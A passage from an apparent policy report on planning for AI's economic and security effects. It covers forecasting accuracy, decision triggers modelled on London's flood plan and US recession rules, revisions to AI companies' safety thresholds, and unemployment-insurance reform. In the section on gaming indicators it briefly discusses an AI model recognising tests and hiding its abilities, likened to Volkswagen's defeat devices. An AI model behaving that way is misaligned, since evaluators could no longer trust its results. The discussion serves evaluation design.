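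The speed of adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described business adoption as flat overall and falling sharply at the largest firms. Adoption then rose throughout 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the share of US firms with 250 or more employees that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October.

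Among US businesses of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half would be using AI in about three more years.

These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. In October 2026 it changed the wording again, from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", to comply with a presidential order. The new name alone could make the next results rise or fall.

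So far, firms have adopted AI quickly but made little use of it. The electricity comparison predicts this for the early years, but a much faster change would look the same at the start. The comparison would weaken if AI agents could reorganise a firm's work themselves, and none of these surveys measures whether they can. A labour ministry probably has longer to prepare than a cybersecurity agency, but it should not count on decades, because employers can leave junior posts unfilled long before they reorganise any work.

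### The record of AI forecasts

Preparing before a milestone is confirmed makes sense only if forecasts are good enough to act on. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

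| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
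| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest forecasting error was about the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of prominent experts, superforecasters and the public, found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve one by 2040, but OpenAI's agents solved one within a year of the panel's launch.

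In an earlier exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, notes that AI benchmark scores also rose faster than these participants expected.

These misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because many share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends, so several of those forecasts were too low when the faster trend continued. After correcting this at the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

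One-year forecasts have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills and the benchmark most relevant to a security planner, where models scored 20 percentage points above the forecast.

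Forecasters also did better on economic effects. Most of the forecasters Todd compared had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

People are also too sure of their forecasts. Carlini asked readers of a personal website for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so different that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

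AI systems can now make forecasts too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier the lead had been about 20 points. A ministry could therefore use AI to update hundreds of forecasts every week at little cost.

But planners mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how many attacks would succeed if water companies replaced their software. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts cited in the paper still rated AI systems below the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

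### Planning with forecasts that have been too late

Planners should aim to be ready for a dangerous capability by the date at which forecasters see perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that it will exist, or earlier if the forecasters' ranges look too narrow. The median forecast is too late a deadline, because the capability is as likely to arrive before that date as after it, and recent capabilities have mostly arrived before their medians. Forecasts of economic effects don't need the same correction, because they have not been too late.

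The right percentage depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose starting on the water companies' software now would waste $10 million if progress is slow, and finishing late would cause $100 million in damage if progress is fast. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is above 10%, so forecasters who put that chance at 30% and 60% would give the government the same advice. Real losses are much harder to estimate, though a government often knows which mistake would be worse.

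Planners also need to check what a forecast is about. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave a 95% chance of this by 2040. But parity here means performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a labour ministry could learn almost nothing about jobs from the forecast.

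One-year forecasts have been more reliable than long ones, so planners can divide a long reform into stages that each rely only on a forecast for the next year. The government in the example could spend its first months listing the companies' outdated systems and agreeing prices with suppliers, which costs little and is useful even if AI progress slows. It would postpone the expensive replacement work until a later forecast or measurement supported it.

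## Deciding in advance what a measurement will trigger

A government that postpones expensive work until the evidence is stronger has to decide what evidence would be strong enough. If it waits for the measurement before deciding, officials may use up the adaptation buffer arguing about how to interpret it. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand settles much of that argument. Flood planners and economists have used triggers for decades, and AI planners can learn from some that were late or wrong.

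### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners take an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on, and choose a signpost for each assumption that could fail, which is an event or measurement that would show it failing. Suppose a plan for cyberattacks assumes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by at least six months. The signpost would be the measured lag, and a lag of four months would mean the plan allows too much time.

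*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts and triggers with a map of alternative measures. The action a trigger starts may protect the plan, correct it or take advantage of an opportunity. If the plan's basic assumptions have failed, planners reassess the whole plan.

The map shows how long each measure will work. Every measure has an adaptation tipping point, the conditions in which it no longer meets the plan's objectives, and a sell-by date, when those conditions arrive. A sea wall might become too low after half a metre of sea-level rise, which could take 40 years in one scenario and 60 in another. Planners need only a rough date, because they will keep measuring the sea. They draw each measure like a metro line, with a terminus where it stops working and stations where they could change to another.

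Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that existing policy would work for about 30 years, and that improvements would add about ten. After that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes, or keep the lake at its present level with large pumps. The map shows, before anything is built, that choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts.

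There is little evidence that the method improves decisions. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers, 167 of which contained a case study. Only 68 of those case studies involved the people affected, and their involvement doesn't mean that anyone adopted a plan. The review found that guidance for planners contains little about carrying plans out, and that long-term funding remains a problem. Dewar had warned that nobody can prove a planning method works by watching one plan, because there is no competing plan to compare it with.

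### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, has run long enough to show how its dates change. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan in 2012. According to the agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences protect 1.42 million people and property worth more than £321 billion.

The agency monitors ten indicators, each with a stated use. It uses sea level, extreme water levels and river flows in its flood models. It uses the condition of the walls and the operation of the Thames Barrier to judge progress, and it may change the policy for an area if population or property changes. The other indicators cover erosion, habitats, the value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk.

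The Thames Barrier is a row of gates that the Environment Agency closes to keep storm tides out of London. The agency aims to close them no more than 50 times a year on average, because frequent use leaves less time for maintenance and obstructs shipping. With higher walls upstream, it could leave the gates open on more high tides, so it projects when closures will reach the limit and uses that date as the deadline for raising the walls. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) describes how planners set decision points using the time each project needs and an allowance for uncertainty.

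When projections change, the agency moves the deadlines but keeps the planned heights of the defences. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results of the first full review:

| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
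| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved 15 years earlier even though barrier closures showed no clear trend. The agency had closed the gates five times or fewer in most years, but 50 times in 2013–14, and by 2021 it had found no statistically significant increase. Its monitoring review pointed to an earlier deadline because sea-level projections and the estimate of present high tides had both risen. Waiting for a significant rise in closures could have left years less for planning.

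The agency also kept every option for the barrier open, because its economic review found that the options' costs and benefits had become much closer. It will reassess them all by 2030. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. It has kept roughly to that schedule, and published a summary of the 15-year monitoring review in August 2026 (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*, 2023).

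Even the revised dates may be too late. That same month, Greenwich Wire (2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because they were using the gates more often than expected. The IET, a British engineering institution, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. If the work takes that long, the government would have to choose an option sometime between 2020 and 2030.

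People planning for advanced AI can copy much of this approach. They can commit to an action, such as replacing water companies' control software, and adjust its date as new measurements come in. They can also decide what each indicator is for before paying to collect it.

Five-yearly reviews would be too infrequent for an AI plan. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, AI time horizons would grow more than 600-fold between two such reviews. An AI plan needs a review every few months, and an extra one when a model's time horizon is well above the trend.

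London's planners also have a clear standard, since the barrier protects the centre against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Governments have not agreed on a comparable level of tolerable harm from AI. AI companies and employers may also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold, a problem planners do not face when they measure sea levels.

### How sure to be before acting

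The 10% threshold for starting work on the water companies' software comes from a general rule. Suppose an action costs C and would avert a loss of L if the harm is really coming. If the probability of the harm is p, acting saves p × L on average. It is worthwhile when that saving exceeds the cost, or:

p > C / L

With a cost of $10 million and a loss of $100 million, as in that example, the threshold is 10%.

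An alarm often raises the probability that a model has a dangerous capability by less than people expect. Suppose the probability is 5% before testing. The test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that do not. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have the capability and the test would catch 40 of them. It would also give 95 false alarms among the other 950. Of the 135 alarms, 40 would be real, so one alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 30%.

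Acting on an alarm would be justified even though seven in ten would be false, because the 30% chance that an alarm is correct is three times the 10% needed to justify the $10 million action. Officials who judged the test only by how often it was wrong would switch off a useful warning.

The government could instead require alarms from two independent tests. Of the 50 dangerous models, 32 would set off both (80% of 80%), along with only 9 or 10 safe ones. This raises the probability that a flagged model is dangerous to about 77%. But the government would miss 36% of the dangerous models, up from 20% with one test.

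Which rule is better depends on how much the action costs. The table gives the total cost for all 1,000 models, which is the cost of the actions taken plus a $100 million loss for each dangerous model missed.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Total if acting costs $10 million | Total if acting costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 50 | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Act on one alarm | 10 | $2.35 billion | $1.68 billion |
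| Wait for two alarms | 18 | $2.22 billion | $2.01 billion |

At $10 million, waiting for the second test is slightly cheaper if its result arrives at once. That advantage disappears if the test takes three months and the harm could come sooner. At $5 million, the government should act on one alarm. It can also combine the two rules by starting cheap preparations after one alarm and saving expensive measures for the second, as the flood agencies in Bangladesh did with their two-stage trigger.

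These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. AI tests often share tasks or methods, and a model that hides its ability in one may hide it in another. If two tests always gave the same result, a second alarm would leave the probability at 30%. The figures also depend on the starting estimate. If the initial chance had been 1%, one alarm would have raised it to only about 7%, too low to justify the $10 million action.

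The rule is least helpful for extreme catastrophes. If L is large enough, C / L is almost zero, so nearly any alarm would justify nearly any action. Planners then have to argue about the size of the loss and whether the action would prevent it. A more accurate test will not settle either question.

### Two triggers for recessions

Economists have experience with these problems. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed sending money to US households automatically at the start of a recession. Her trigger, now called the Sahm rule, is met when the latest three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. In past data, this happened within a few months of the start of every US recession since 1970.

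Congress never adopted the payments, but it had created a different trigger in 1970. The Extended Benefits programme gives unemployed people more weeks of insurance payments when unemployment in their state is high and rising. All states must use a trigger based on the share of insured workers who are claiming benefits. They can add a second trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which also counts jobseekers who are not claiming benefits.

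| | Sahm rule | Extended Benefits, total unemployment trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Three-month average of the national unemployment rate | Three-month average of the state's unemployment rate |
| Threshold | At least 0.5 points above the lowest average in the previous 12 months | At least 6.5%, and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years |
| Action | None in law | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits, or 20 if the rate reaches 8% |
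| Switching off | No separate rule | When either condition fails, but not within the first 13 weeks |

The Sahm rule gave a signal in August 2024, when the government published the July unemployment rate. The average for May to July was 4.13%, compared with 3.6% a year earlier, a rise of 0.53 points. No recession followed. Sahm had cautioned that part of the increase came from new jobseekers, including immigrants, rather than layoffs. Under the original proposal, the government would have paid out 0.7% of GDP, or about $200 billion. Some of that money would have reached people who needed it, since unemployment had risen, but the rule could not distinguish a growing workforce from falling employment.

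Both triggers use three-month averages so that one odd month does not set them off, but averaging also delays the signal. If unemployment rose by 0.1 percentage points every month, the Sahm rule would take six months to trigger, plus the time to publish the figures.

A slower rise might never set off the rule. If AI added 0.04 points a month to the unemployment rate, the rate would rise by only 0.48 points in any 12 months, just below the threshold. After five years, unemployment would be 2.4 points higher and the rule would still not have been set off. A trigger for gradual job losses therefore needs to compare unemployment with a fixed baseline, such as the 2025 average, as well as with the recent past.

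Extended Benefits has a related fault when unemployment stays high. Suppose a state's rate rises from 5% to 7% and stays there. The benefits switch on, but after two years the state is comparing 7% with 7%, so they switch off while people are still out of work. This began to happen after the 2008 financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily allowed states to look back three years instead of two. The rule should have kept benefits on while people still needed them, even if unemployment had stopped rising.

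The 13-week minimum works better because it keeps payments from stopping and starting whenever the rate moves slightly across the threshold. People planning for AI could get the same effect by setting the threshold for ending a measure below the one for starting it.

### Conditional pacing of AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. IFP points out that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and proposes making it conditional. The government and companies would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, they would consider moving researchers and computing power to other work.

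Some of these resources could go to diffusion, by serving more users with existing models and building new applications. Others could make further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's resilience. AI could still advance much faster than it does now. IFP mainly wants to avoid jumps as large as Mythos arriving so often that nobody can prepare for them.

A conditional rule might also help people who disagree about the future to agree on policy. People who doubt that automation will speed up AI progress much should expect research to stay below the threshold, so they have less reason to object to the rule. IFP also worries that, without a plan, politicians might respond to a serious incident with cruder measures. One example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also stop people from using AI to solve other problems.

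IFP recommends that CAISI, as the US government's AI testing body was called until 2026, write guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators, but it does not ask anyone to commit to particular ones. The guidelines would cover human oversight of automated research and how to move resources while keeping the companies commercially viable. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of a shift, so the proposal is closer to a mandatory review than to an automatic slowdown. IFP does not think that present levels of automation justify pacing.

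A stricter version might read:

> Every quarter, outside assessors estimate how much AI has sped up progress at each leading company. If two estimates in a row are twofold or higher, the company moves a fifth of its computing power for automated research to safety work within 30 days. It may move that computing power back once the assessors find that its safeguards are adequate for the faster pace.

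The recession triggers suggest how this one could fail. Requiring two estimates reduces false alarms but adds at least three months. During that time, METR's time horizons would grow by almost 80% if they doubled every 3.6 months. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would fall below the twofold threshold, although its confidence interval extended to 2.8. If missing a real acceleration would do much more harm than shifting computing power unnecessarily, the threshold should be lower.

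The rule also stays in force until the safeguards have been tested, even if progress slows. Progress might have slowed because the company moved its computing power, and moving it back would bring back the danger.

### Automatic action or mandatory review

The main advantage of automatic action is that it saves time. In the water company example, if officials waited for a closed model to cross the threshold, the six-month decision alone could use up the whole buffer. Automatic action is also harder to stop by lobbying, because opponents have to change a rule in public instead of persuading officials to delay.

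A review lets people notice when a measurement is misleading. In August 2024, a panel of economists could have looked at the new jobseekers and recommended smaller payments or none. Reviews matter even more for AI, because a score can jump after a test leaks or assessors find a better way to prompt a model. But reviews can be delayed, as they were at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had to be sued before it began some of them.

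Whether a measurement triggers action automatically or prompts a human decision can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Automatic action suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as giving defenders early access to a model, ordering a second evaluation or releasing a small preparedness fund. It also suits payments to people who have lost their jobs, because delay causes much of the harm. OpenAI has proposed a safety net that would expand automatically. Measures that could close a company or restrict the public's access to AI need a human decision.

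A government can make action the default and let a named official stop it. For example, new safeguards could take effect 14 days after an alarm unless the official publishes a reason for blocking them. The official could then prevent an obvious error from leading to a bad policy, but would have to take responsibility for inaction. This rule works only if the official has the legal authority to act and cannot extend the 14 days indefinitely.

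### Gaming the indicator

Once money or restrictions depend on a number, people have a reason to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. California's new questions about AI apply to layoffs of 50 or more people, so an employer could avoid them by dismissing 49. An AI company that would face costly safeguards at a certain score could try less hard to find out everything its model can do. A company that wanted to impress investors could raise its score by training the model on the test questions.

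The test subject can also behave differently during the test. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI model that recognises a test might do something similar without any instruction from its developer. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Evaluators can similarly compare an AI model's test results with records of how it behaves in normal use.

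Assessors can make gaming harder by keeping test questions secret, changing them often and not announcing in advance which models they will test. They can also combine indicators that different people control. For example, a trigger for job losses could use payroll records as well as employers' layoff notices, because a company can more easily choose how to explain a layoff than hide the missing wages.

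If a government keeps both the threshold and the test material secret, companies cannot prepare for the threshold and the public cannot check that officials acted when they should have. It is usually better to publish the threshold and the action it triggers, and to keep only the test material secret.

### When companies move their own thresholds

The simplest way to avoid a trigger is to rewrite it. AI companies write their own safety policies and can change them, and several did so in 2025 and 2026:

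| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, and said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security level had to withstand |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation |
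| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause by itself if it could not put the required safeguards in place |
| September 2026 | Google | Added tiers below its thresholds for weapons and misalignment |

Some of these changes made the policies stricter. Google DeepMind, for example, began to cover manipulation a few months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, a similar risk. Revising thresholds also lets a company correct mistakes it made when it knew less about its models.

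The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change is harder to defend. The company narrowed the security standard about a week before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. This lowered the level of protection itself, whereas the Thames planners move the date for raising a wall but keep its planned height.

Anthropic explained the 2026 change partly by competition. It argued that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. If that is right, the promise was weak from the start, because a company pays the full cost of its own pause while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a pause would cost the company $1 billion and avert a $20 billion disaster, of which the company would bear $2 billion. Society should want the pause if the chance of disaster is above 5%, but the company gains from it only if the chance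 is above 50%.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies should not be making this judgement. They focus mainly on military AI, but the argument applies more widely. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate how large a risk is and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level that people accept in everyday life.

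A limit like Starr's could not directly replace capability thresholds. Assessors would still have to estimate, with little data, how many deaths a model with a given skill might cause. Companies also know more about their models than any government does. But a public body could set the tolerable level of harm and require companies to show how their thresholds keep harm within it.

Governments could also limit how companies change the thresholds. They could require a company to publish and explain each proposed change, and to wait perhaps 90 days before weakening a safeguard. The old threshold would still apply to any model already in training. The company could still correct mistakes, but it could not lower the standard for a model about to fail it.

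## Plans for jobs and income

Governments do not know whether AI will leave most jobs unchanged, remove many jobs in a few occupations and cities, or permanently reduce how much work employers need people to do. They can prepare for all three by starting with measures that would help in any case and agreeing now on what to add if job losses pass set thresholds.

### A plan in stages

The table sketches such a plan for the United States. The thresholds and setup times are illustrative, and officials would have to test the thresholds against past data.

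| Situation | Indicator and threshold | Action | Responsible body | Setup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | None | Repair unemployment insurance, publish monthly data on layoffs and hiring, start a public wealth fund | Congress and state employment departments | Months for the data, two or three years for new benefit rules and software |
| Concentrated job loss | In any region or occupation group, unemployment claims average 50% above their 2025 level for three months, or employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falls 10% below it | Longer benefits, wage insurance and paid training for jobseekers there | State employment departments, with federal money | About a year if Congress has already passed the law |
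| Lasting fall in demand for labour | The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work stays 3 points below its 2025 average for six quarters while the economy grows | A vote within 90 days on cash payments to all adults and on taxing capital more and wages less | Congress and the Treasury | One or two years for payments and taxes, decades for a large fund |

Measured against 2022, the rise in Bay Area unemployment claims and the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI would probably have already triggered aid for concentrated job losses. People without work needed an income whether or not AI was the cause.

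The threshold for a lasting fall in employment is harder to set, because a slow recovery from a recession can look the same. Measured against 2007, the United States would have crossed it by 2011, when the economy was growing but employers were still hiring slowly, yet employment in this age group had recovered by 2019. The plan therefore calls for a vote when the threshold is crossed, instead of starting permanent payments automatically.

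### California's executive order

California has gone further than most governments in preparing for job losses from AI. On 21 May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26, directing state agencies to study possible responses and report by fixed dates. The responses include severance standards, employee ownership and "universal basic capital", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026). Universal basic capital means giving everyone a share in assets that earn income.

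*California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the law firm Akin Gump, and *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026), from the law firm Duane Morris, list the main tasks and dates.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2026 | Launch a public dashboard on AI and unemployment claims. Report on early warning signs of job losses |
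| 15 October 2026 | Review training programmes and how unions and employers bargain over AI. Write an "AI playbook" for helping people who lose their jobs. Suggest ways to steer AI towards the public good, possibly using a share of AI companies' revenue |
| 17 November 2026 | Recommend changes to layoff notices, severance pay and help for the long-term unemployed |
| Twice a year until the end of 2027 | Summarise what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring decisions |

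The November recommendations also cover Work Share, an existing programme for employers who cut hours instead of jobs. A firm that would otherwise dismiss 20 of its 100 staff can cut everyone's hours by a fifth, and the state pays each worker a fifth of their weekly unemployment benefit. This suits a temporary fall in sales better than automation, which may eliminate the hours permanently.

The clearest result of the order so far is the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, which the state launched on 25 June, about eight weeks early, according to the Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026). The state has also given nearly $750,000 to the California Workforce Association to write a statewide AI workforce strategy.

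California's legislature passed SB 951, which adds questions about AI to layoff notices, before the recommendations were due. A draft that Duane Morris described in May would have gone further by covering the displacement of as few as 25 workers and requiring employers to tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring. The final law leaves the size thresholds for notices unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends Its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), and requires the state to study hiring instead of having employers report it.

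The order sets dates for reports, but none of its tasks ties a payment to a specific level of unemployment claims. If claims doubled next spring, officials would have good data but would still have to negotiate a response. The order also lacks the force of law, as Akin Gump notes. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, and the next governor could ignore the recommendations unless the legislature turns them into law.

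### Proposals from AI companies and the British government

OpenAI has proposed linking payments to data, which California's order does not do. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's summary of its April 2026 paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", describes "adaptive safety nets". The government would first make sure that existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, could cope with large numbers of claimants. It would then set up cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds.

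OpenAI left those thresholds for others to define. *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous critique, points out that OpenAI's paper does not say who would choose the measures or set the levels. Those choices could determine whether anyone gets paid. A trigger based on a 50% rise in claims from highly exposed occupations would have started payments if applied to the Bay Area, but not if applied to California as a whole, because claims did not surge statewide.

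Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, doubts OpenAI's motives. In 2024 OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports, but its new paper proposes both. Salvaggio accepts that OpenAI may have objected to regulation by a single state, or to the bill's details. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, objects that OpenAI's plan would entangle business with government, and prefers practical reforms to new institutions.

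Neither criticism shows that automatic benefits are a bad idea, but OpenAI's record is a reason to wait and see whether it supports an actual bill. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop its proposals and had received more than 400 responses by June.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) grouped policy ideas by scenario and offered them for discussion and research. For almost any future, it listed training grants, tax incentives for employers to keep and retrain staff, fewer corporate tax loopholes and faster permits for AI infrastructure. If job losses were moderate, governments could add special assistance for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or AI output. If change were very fast, they could also create national wealth funds and rely more on consumption taxes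 or new taxes on business.

This arrangement lets people with different forecasts agree on where to start. But Anthropic did not give figures a government could use to tell which scenario it was in. It also placed wealth funds in the fastest scenario, where a fund would have the least time to grow.

In January 2026 the British government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, with a panel of outside experts, to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers. The government also aimed to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. As announced, the unit does not pay benefits or set thresholds at which ministers must respond. The training target counts people who take a course, so the government could meet it even if the training helped no one find a job.

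### Repairing unemployment insurance

*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, argues for improving unemployment insurance instead of creating AI-specific programmes. Every US state already runs unemployment insurance, and nobody knows which workers AI will affect. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever. A special subsidy for radiologists would have wasted money, whereas unemployment insurance pays only people who lose their jobs.

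Unemployment insurance reaches few of the unemployed. Nearly 75% of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026). *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US think tank, gives almost the same figure, but for people who were "potentially eligible". The difference between the two groups matters because 55% of those who did not apply thought they were ineligible. Many were probably right, since the unemployed include people who resigned, have used up their benefits or have never had a job.

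Munis also reports that only about 55% of applicants receive benefits. If a quarter of unemployed people apply, about one in seven unemployed people receives benefits. People laid off by large employers are more likely to apply, and more than half applied after the layoffs that researchers used to check California's tracker.

Even workers who qualify for unemployment benefits may not get enough to retrain or move. Benefits usually end after 26 weeks, though Massachusetts pays for up to 30 weeks and Florida and North Carolina for only 12. Benefits were originally meant to replace half of a worker's wages, but in many states they now replace about 30% or less. Under California's $450 weekly cap, a programmer who earned $120,000 a year would receive less than a fifth of that pay. Such caps leave a larger gap for AI-exposed workers in well-paid office jobs than for most claimants. Longer or higher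 benefits would not help new graduates who haven't found a job, unless Congress changed the rules on work history.

*A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, by the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, says that bipartisan commissions in 1980 and 1996 recommended basic improvements to unemployment insurance that Congress never made. Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer have included many of these changes in bills. An earlier version of their plan would have required every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and paid $250 a week to jobseekers the system leaves out, including recent graduates.

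NELP cites the pandemic as a reason to make these changes before a crisis. When millions of people lost their jobs in 2020, Congress created three new programmes, which state offices had to run with outdated software, few staff and the lowest funding in 50 years. Payments arrived late, and organised criminals exploited the programmes. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits totalled $100–135 billion.

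Equitable Growth supports repairing unemployment insurance but doubts that this would be enough. Benefits give people time to find another job, which helps little if their kind of job has disappeared. In the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007, many claimants used up their benefits before finding work, even after Congress extended them. The system also depends mainly on payroll taxes. If AI reduced total wages, those taxes would raise less just when more people needed benefits.

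A reader of The Argument took this further. If AI could do every job more cheaply than a person, the government would have to drop the time limit, then the requirement to look for work, then the requirement to have had a job. It would end up with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

This objection is strong if the fall in demand for labour lasts, but it doesn't weaken the case for repairs now. Payments designed in response to AI would probably go through the same state offices and computers, and the pandemic showed what happens when those are not ready. The repairs would also help in an ordinary recession.

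### Evidence on retraining and wage insurance

Training is the most common promise to displaced workers, but its results vary widely. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly chose which jobseekers in 28 areas of the United States could get federal money for training. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that gave training and longer benefits to people who lost their jobs to imports. Government investigators decided who qualified, and some approved more cases than others, so Hyman could estimate the programme's effect by comparing workers who had lenient investigators with workers who had strict ones.

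*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train people for a particular industry, often with employers' help.

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The US trade programme's version, for workers aged 50 or over, paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would have lost $24,000 over two years and received the maximum. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just above the age limit when they lost their jobs with people who were just below it. In the 1990s, Canada tested a more generous scheme, which replaced 75% of lost earnings for people who found full-time work within 26 weeks.

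| Programme | Result |
|---|---|
| US federal training money | No clear gain in earnings within 30 months, compared with counselling and job-search help alone |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | About $50,000 more in total earnings over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end |
| Training for a particular industry | Earnings higher by just over 10% to about 40%, depending on the programme |
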